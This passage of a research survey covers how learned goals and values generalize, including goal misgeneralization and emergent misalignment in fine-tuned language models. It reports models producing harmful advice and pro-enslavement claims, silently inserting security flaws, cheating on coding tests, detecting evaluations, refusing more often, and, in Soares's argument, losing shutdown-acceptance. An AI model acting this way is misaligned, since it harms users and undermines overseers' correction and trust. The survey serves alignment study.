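| Adds feature interactions, but no effects of one feature on another's value | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| Has neither of these | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

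The variant with feature interactions can give "red cross" a value of its own, in addition to the values of red and cross. It did worse than the main model, but it also lacks the effects of one feature on another's value, which Brown and Young left out to limit the number of parameters. The fair comparison is with the model that has neither interactions nor those effects, and there the interactions reduced the error from 0.177 to 0.161.

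Fitting each agent's feature values directly to its choices, instead of predicting them from training, better shows how additive the agents were. The error is 0.125 with these fitted values and 0.092 with a separate value for every object. Compared with equal probabilities, sums of feature values achieve about 88% of the improvement possible with a single score per object. The rest depends on particular combinations of colour and shape.

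These agents therefore extended their goals to new objects mostly by adding up feature values. The setting makes that result more likely because every object has one colour and one shape, and Brown and Young note that less separable goals may not follow the same rule. They also used only one network design, one training algorithm and at most two training stages. Language models go through many more stages, so it would take separate evidence to show whether their values combine in this way.

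### Training on the levels that separate two goals

Langosco and colleagues showed that including a few levels with a misplaced coin in training can be enough to prevent an agent from pursuing the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how to prevent this when such levels are very rare.

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, returns range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets an average return at most 0.01 below the maximum. Ordinary training optimizes the average return but never reaches the exact maximum, so it may produce this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can fall within the allowed shortfall from the maximum if the share of levels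 where the two goals require different behavior is no larger than that shortfall.

Their alternative uses regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent actually gets:

regret(π, level) = max V(π′, level) − V(π, level)

Here π is the agent's policy, V is its expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese does perfectly when the cheese is in the corner, so the adversary selects levels where the cheese is elsewhere and the regret can be as high as 1.

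Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels. If the agent can see the whole level, this follows because a single policy could act optimally on every level and have zero regret, so an agent within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on each level.

In practice, the adversary has to find the right levels and estimate the regret. One method keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another also makes small edits to the stored levels.

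When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training taught agents the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. All the regret-based methods taught the right goal at 1%, and some did so at even lower shares. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training also succeeded at 1%. The share of levels separating the goals that an agent needs therefore depends on the task, which is consistent with the 2% figure from CoinRun.

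The regret-based methods did less well with keys and chests. They estimated the best possible return on a level as the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so this estimate was too low and the regret was underestimated. With this estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the true best return, the same method was robust at every share above zero that they tested.

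All these methods need a way to reach the separating levels. If none exist in training, a method that only replays levels can't find them, although editing levels can help if the edits can create them. The reward must also be correct on those levels. For example, to teach an agent to prefer a red line to a yellow gem, a designer has to reward the red line when both are present.

### When the goal is known but competence does not extend

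The maze agents usually reached the goal they pursued, but it was uncertain which goal that would be. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite case, in which the goal is given and any failure is one of competence. It tested world models, which are networks that predict the result of an action. A separate planner receives the goal, uses the world model to predict the results of many action sequences, and chooses the one predicted to end closest to it.

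In Push-T, one of the training tasks, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The test tasks use the same environment with different goals:

- Avoid-T requires the agent to move to a corner region without touching the block.
- Stack-T requires it to place the block over the target shape, turned the opposite way.
- Anti-goal requires it to push the block away from the target.

Nam and colleagues checked that the positions and actions in the test tasks were each within the range of the training data. Many combinations of these positions and actions were rare or absent in that data, because it came from experts pushing the block to its target. The table shows how often planning succeeded.

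| Task | LeWorldModel, from images | Sensorimotor World Model, from images | Transformer given true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T | 27.3% | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Stack-T | 46.0% | 32.0% | 70.7% |
| Anti-goal | 56.7% | 50.7% | 81.3% |

LeWorldModel's result on Avoid-T is surprising because the task involves only simple movement. One possible cause is that experts far from the block nearly always move towards it, so a world model can ignore the action and predict the next image from the current one without losing accuracy in training. When Nam and colleagues substituted other familiar actions, the model's internal representation changed less in situations where the experts' behaviour was most predictable. State and action had occurred together too consistently in training, as had the coin and the end of the level.

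The transformer that received true positions trained on the same expert data and succeeded every time on Avoid-T, so biased data can't be the whole explanation. The Sensorimotor World Model also kept its accuracy. It is trained partly to infer the action from two successive states, which favors representations that capture the effects of actions.

Using true positions did not remove the difficulty when the agent had to move the block. The transformer's five-step prediction error was 1.2 times as high on Avoid-T as on Push-T, but 476 times as high on Stack-T. In free movement, the new position is roughly the old position plus the effect of the action, so a model can reuse what it has learned about each. During contact, the effect of the same push depends on the block's position and orientation. Nam and colleagues connect this to earlier theory in which additive functions are the easiest to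 extend to unseen combinations.

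## Fine-tuned language models: how trained values carry over to new situations

To study how trained values carry over to new situations, researchers fine-tune a language model on one narrow kind of example and test it on subjects that the examples never mention. "Values" here means stable patterns in what a model writes and does, with no assumption about inner experience. The maze agents chose between objects that each had one colour and one shape, so researchers could withhold a combination such as a red circle from training. They can't withhold honesty or concern for the user in the same way, because these values have no fixed appearance. Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it doesn't.

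### Insecure code and harmful advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers. None of the requests mentioned security, and every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer change the copy. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

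The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who complained about their husband hire a killer. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they sampled answers to eight open-ended questions and used an unmodified GPT-4o to score each answer for harm and filter out incoherent ones.

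| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Weaker models, such as GPT-4o-mini | Insecure code | Almost none |

The researchers selected the questions, so these rates don't show how often such a model would cause harm in ordinary use. To find the cause of the effect, they also trained models on three control datasets:

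- Secure code: similar requests, answered with code that has no flaws.
- Compliance: examples in which the model carries out harmful requests instead of refusing.
- Benign purpose: the same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching.

None of these produced similar misalignment. Since the benign-purpose data contain the same code, exposure to insecure code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention implied by the answers matters. An assistant acts against the user when it adds a flaw to their program without telling them, but not when they asked for the flaw.

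Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of safety training. In the compliance control, models trained to comply carried out harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests.

Training data without code can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and then trained GPT-4o on 14,927 of those sequences, leaving out the instruction. The data contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question's format resembled the training data. They cite other work that found misalignment rates of up to 40% after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

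Betley and colleagues distinguish these results from goal misgeneralization. Langosco's coin agent competently pursued one wrong goal, whereas these models behaved badly in many ways that served no common goal.

### Old bird names

This kind of spread does not require harmful training data. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only 208 examples, in which the user asked for the name of a bird species and the answer was a 19th-century name that people no longer use.

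The model then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889, and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In a similar experiment, training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia made the model respond as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s.

### Why a local learner would not spread in this way

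A nearest-neighbour learner that had stored only the bird examples would answer the question about US states with an old bird name, because every stored answer is one. If it had also stored the model's earlier training data, the closest questions would be about the states, and it would probably answer 50. To answer 38, a learner has to combine the period implied by the bird names with separate knowledge about the states in that period.

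The same applies to insecure code. The closest fine-tuning example to "I feel bored" is some request for a program, so a nearest-neighbour learner would reply with code. Betley and colleagues saw this in a base model, which had no earlier training as an assistant. After fine-tuning, it answered every question with code, so they had to put the questions inside a web programming task to test it. In that setting, base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike those trained on secure code. The effect therefore does not require training as an assistant.

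A simple calculation shows how a shared feature could spread harmful behaviour. Let h be a model's tendency to act against the user in any context, and c an additional tendency that applies only to code. Training on insecure code requires

h + c = 1

The model can fit the training data equally well with a tendency that is entirely specific to code (h = 0, c = 1) or entirely general (h = 1, c = 0). The fit with the smallest squared weights is h = c = 0.5, so half the tendency carries over to every other subject. Memorization leak in kernel machines follows the same arithmetic. The harm here comes from the general part, whereas in memorization leak the general part was the correct rule and the specific part was the problem.

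Betley, Cocola and colleagues use probability to explain the bird result. They compare three descriptions of the model: a modern assistant, a speaker from the 19th century, and an assistant that speaks like someone from the 19th century only when discussing birds. If a modern assistant would give an old name one time in ten and a 19th-century speaker nine times in ten, the 208 answers would favour the 19th-century speaker over the modern assistant by a factor of 9²⁰⁸, or more than 10¹⁹⁸.

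However, the third description fits the data just as well, so the choice between the last two depends on which is simpler for the network. GPT-4.1's original training text included many 19th-century speakers and presumably none who spoke that way only about birds. A short fine-tuning run probably reuses the features learned from this text. Betley, Cocola and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues, who trained models on harmful medical advice. A model that was harmful only about medicine needed larger weights to fit the data equally well than one that was harmful in general. The preference for low-degree functions similarly arises because they require smaller weights.

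This explanation came after the results. Betley, Cocola and colleagues have no general theory that predicts how far the effects of training on a given dataset will spread, and they expect one to be hard to find.

### Evidence from inside the models

Several studies have looked for the shared features directly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues summarize three lines of evidence on emergent misalignment:

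- Soligo and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to misalignment. Removing it reduced misaligned behaviour.
- Chen and colleagues found persona vectors, directions that correspond to character traits. Adding or subtracting them changed the level of misalignment.
- Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features of which only a few are active at once. Training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which was then active on questions unrelated to code.

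The first two are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the activity and the behaviour changed with it. But a direction that controls a trait may not contain everything the model has learned about that trait. In a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on both Betley studies, Zershaaneh Qureshi compares such a direction to a dial that controls "evil" behaviour without explaining the model's full concept of evil.

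Betley, Cocola and colleagues found similar evidence for a topic, Israel. They trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when a user asked for a dish, and it then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Features related to Israel in general became more active, but features related to Israeli food did not. Training had thus strengthened features that apply to politics as well as food.

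### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

If harmful behaviour spreads through a general feature, harmless examples on other subjects should counteract it. In the calculation above, adding ordinary conversations to the training data would require h = 0. The insecure code still requires h + c = 1, so c would rise to 1, and the harmful tendency would appear only in code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the prompt resembled the coding examples, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Training on the insecure code first and harmless conversations afterward left a similar problem.

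Betley and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' finding that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause emergent misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues, using suitable prompts, found misalignment in models whose training data contained only 5% insecure code. They also retested the benign-purpose data and found that GPT-4.1 was misaligned after training on it, but only when the prompt contained cues from the training requests. Stating a benign purpose had therefore limited the misalignment to certain contexts without preventing it.

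Even then, the behaviour spread beyond the trained task. In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes that were harmful if they contained seafood and normal otherwise. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, the model gave no misaligned answers to three ordinary questions, but 1.4–8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions mentioned the sea, fishing or seafood. The normal recipes showed that recipes in general should be harmless, but nothing in the data distinguished seafood recipes from other topics related to the sea. Gaps in the training data therefore affect how values generalize, as they do for colours and shapes.

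A context that was absent from training can change the model's behaviour. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When the prompt gave the date as 1984, the year the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator.

In another of their experiments, strings of digits indicated which US president the model should imitate, with the president's number always in the same position. The model applied the code to presidents withheld from training in some runs but not in others. In the successful runs, accuracy on the withheld presidents rose quickly from chance to perfect, with no sign of the change in the training error. As with Hinton's family trees, a good fit to the training examples did not show which rule the network had learned.

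### Whether beneficial behaviour spreads too

The same mechanism might spread good behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested this at OpenAI using realistic generated conversations that call for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering.

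These conversations replaced 5% of the data in otherwise standard reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone. In the table, "significantly better" means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, after correcting for the number of tests.

| Behaviour rewarded in the added conversations | Domains | Tests | Better than the comparison model | Significantly better |
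|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial traits | All 12 | 53 of many kinds | 44 | 30 |
| Beneficial traits | Health only | 19 outside health | 17 | 14 |
| General helpfulness | All 12 | 10 of several kinds | – | 0 |

The second row is the closest counterpart to the insecure-code experiment. After training on conversations about health, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on programming tasks that are impossible without cheating. Those conversations would give a local learner no reason to change how it writes programs. The score on a test of broad misalignment improved by 3.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reward appears to have mattered, because the same conversations did not help when training rewarded only general helpfulness (last row). With the reward for beneficial traits, scores on seven of those ten tests improved significantly.

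Part of the improvement may come from more frequent refusals. The model trained in all domains refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Even when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only requests that both models answered, the model trained in all domains did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Training for beneficial traits may also limit how far the effects of later harmful training spread. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model rewarded for beneficial traits dropped by 0.08 on the broad misalignment test, while a comparison model dropped by 0.36. Both got worse at health questions. The comparison model had not gone through this stage of reinforcement learning, so the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the reward for beneficial traits.

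### The dispute over values and skills

These experiments bear on an older dispute about what will happen as AI systems become more capable and face situations far from their training. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects a system's skills to generalize much further than its alignment. He argues that a system can learn the same principles of accurate and useful thinking from many different tasks, because the same logic applies to all of them. But those principles serve almost any goal equally well, so nothing comparable draws the system towards the goals its developers intended.

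Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction and gave people hunger and sexual desire because these led to reproduction at the time. People later became intelligent enough to understand this, but they did not adopt reproduction as their goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it. Soares also expects existing safeguards, such as a willingness to be shut down, to weaken as a system becomes more skilled, because it can achieve few goals after a shutdown.

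A related argument is that a model's mistakes in values, unlike its mistakes in skills, tend to go unnoticed. A model that has learned that every fourth year is a leap year will count one day too many in 1900. A program that uses the count may then fail, and the model can trace the error. If training meant to teach kindness also rewarded some flattery because the raters enjoyed it, the flattery would not make a program fail. Even if the model noticed the habit, whether it dropped it would depend on the values it already had. Training for skills also needs less precision, because even a badly designed task usually rewards better reasoning, whereas only well-designed feedback rewards the intended values.

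Values may also be harder to extend because observations can't show which concepts they should use. A model that predicts events can replace the concept of a person with another if that improves its predictions, but a model that is supposed to protect people must keep the concept and apply it correctly to unfamiliar cases. It also has to identify which facts matter. For example, work in return for food and lodging until a debt is repaid may be bonded labour if the worker can't leave, even if the offer sounds fair. Careful moral reasoning won't help if the description leaves out that fact and the model doesn't request it.

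One response is to build into an AI system a method for extending its values to new situations, instead of relying on more data or larger models. The system would first detect that a situation is unfamiliar, then find the concepts that matter, and only then weigh them. A drawback is that the same abilities would probably also extend the system's skills.

Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so good judgement should extend further than the ability to act. Reward models, which score another model's outputs during training, are often much smaller than the models they train. Language models also seem to judge ethical questions about as well as people, because their training text contains so many human judgements. And a judge can treat uncertain outcomes as bad,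 usually without losing much, while an agent that is unsure how to do something may fail.

### An earlier experiment with kernel learners

An experiment from 2023–24 gives some support to the view that human judgements are easy to extend. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, gave kernel learners short descriptions of 50 actions that people had rated for morality. The learners tried out 25 of the actions and received scores based on the ratings. They then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

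Each learner's kernel came from a different language model's judgement of how similar the actions are. In the simplest case, there are two known actions with ratings y₁ and y₂ and a similarity of p to each other, and the new action has a similarity of q to both. The learner then predicts

q(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + p)

Suppose 0 is a neutral rating, two kinds of theft have ratings of −2 and −3, and p is 0.25. If the kernel gives a third kind of theft a similarity of q = 0.5, the prediction is −2. If the kernel mostly reflects wording and gives q = 0.1, the prediction is only −0.4, and the learner may try the action.

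Kernels that agreed more closely with people's similarity judgements led to higher scores and fewer immoral choices, including on unseen actions. The results were similar for other judgements, such as honesty and fairness, except that a human-like kernel did not significantly help with judging how difficult unseen actions are. When the learners had to predict the length of a description instead, human-like similarities were no longer the best.

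A learner that depends on similar examples can therefore extend value judgements to new cases if another system supplies suitable similarities, just as a hat detector helped the nearest-neighbour learner with the faces. But these learners received a reward for following the ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that a system that can predict human judgements will act on them.

### How the arguments compare with the experiments

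Emergent misalignment is a reason to doubt that good judgement leads to good behaviour. An unmodified GPT-4o could recognize the misaligned answers its fine-tuned copy produced. Fine-tuning may have damaged the copy's own judgement, but the knowledge GPT-4o started with did not keep the copy aligned. Even if Millidge's claim about judgement is correct, developers would still need a way to make that judgement control what the model does.

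The results fit Soares's view in that a few hundred or thousand examples can change a model's values while leaving many of its skills intact. They don't fit the idea that nothing steers values towards particular patterns. The fine-tuned models moved towards recognizable characters, such as a hostile assistant or a 19th-century speaker, rather than arbitrary collections of habits. Jagadeesh and colleagues moved a model towards a more beneficial character. Pre-training thus seems to provide several such characters, and later training strengthens one or another.

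It is less clear how strongly beneficial traits occur together. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.107, though this was more than chance would produce. A single factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3–20.8% in shuffled data. A model that improves on one test may therefore improve little on another.

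The evidence on feedback is mixed. General helpfulness training did not improve results on the alignment tests in the table, which suggests that the intended values need their own reward. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained models about the size of o4-mini on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training, and scores improved on every conversational alignment test except one about blackmail. Training for skills can therefore improve measured alignment, perhaps because careful reasoning raises scores on some tests.

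The seafood experiment supports the concern about concepts. Mentioning a fishing trip changed the model's behaviour, although a person would see that the trip has no bearing on whether to give harmful advice.

None of this settles Soares's main prediction, which is about systems that can reshape the world far beyond their training. Soares also said in advance that good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence against it. The trend with model size is ambiguous too. Emergent misalignment was stronger in more capable models, so both good and bad values may generalize further as models improve.

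### Broadening alignment training

If a model will face decisions unlike those in its training, developers can train it on more kinds of decision, such as whether to evade human control, how to use power if the chance arises, and how to reason about its own goals. They could also vary features that should not affect its decisions, such as the topic, length and tone of a request. The colour and shape experiments support this approach in principle, because adding more combinations helped where adding more images of the same combinations did not. The added training could still fail if it conflicts with the rest, for example if most tasks reward winning at any cost and a few examples praise restraint.

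The main objection to training on these situations is that developers also need them for testing. If a developer trains a model on invented opportunities to escape control and then tests it on similar ones, a good score may show only that the model has learned the right response to that kind of scenario. Any random split into training and test sets has the same weakness. But if the developer keeps these scenarios for testing, the model has to make its most important decisions without having trained on such scenarios.

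Withholding whole domains is a partial solution. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model only on health and tested it on other domains. They trained another without conversations about health or science, and it still improved on health tests. They acknowledge that tests from different domains may depend on the same underlying tendency, such as honesty. They hope training will generalize through such shared tendencies, but this means a model that does well on these tests may still fail in situations where that tendency isn't enough.

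Unusual scenarios can also look artificial, and a model may learn to behave well only when it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, which weakens any conclusion from such tests about behaviour elsewhere. To address this problem, Jagadeesh and colleagues included 16 tests based on real user conversations. Their model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests.

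Developers can also train on documents about good behaviour, which leaves more of the decisions for testing. The OpenAI researchers did this in midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. They trained one model on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose aligned actions, and another on the same number in which they choose misaligned ones. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the first model scored higher, as expected. In conversations and longer tasks, the two models scored about the same on average, and on some tests the model trained on misaligned examples did better.

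In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had more success training models on documents that discuss the model's own specification, which sets out how it should behave. They then gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed. The OpenAI models had no alignment fine-tuning after the documents, which may explain part of the difference in success. Li, Wichers and colleagues' documents could influence how the models generalized from the later fine-tuning examples, much as the first goal influenced what the maze agents learned from the second in the latent policy gradients model.
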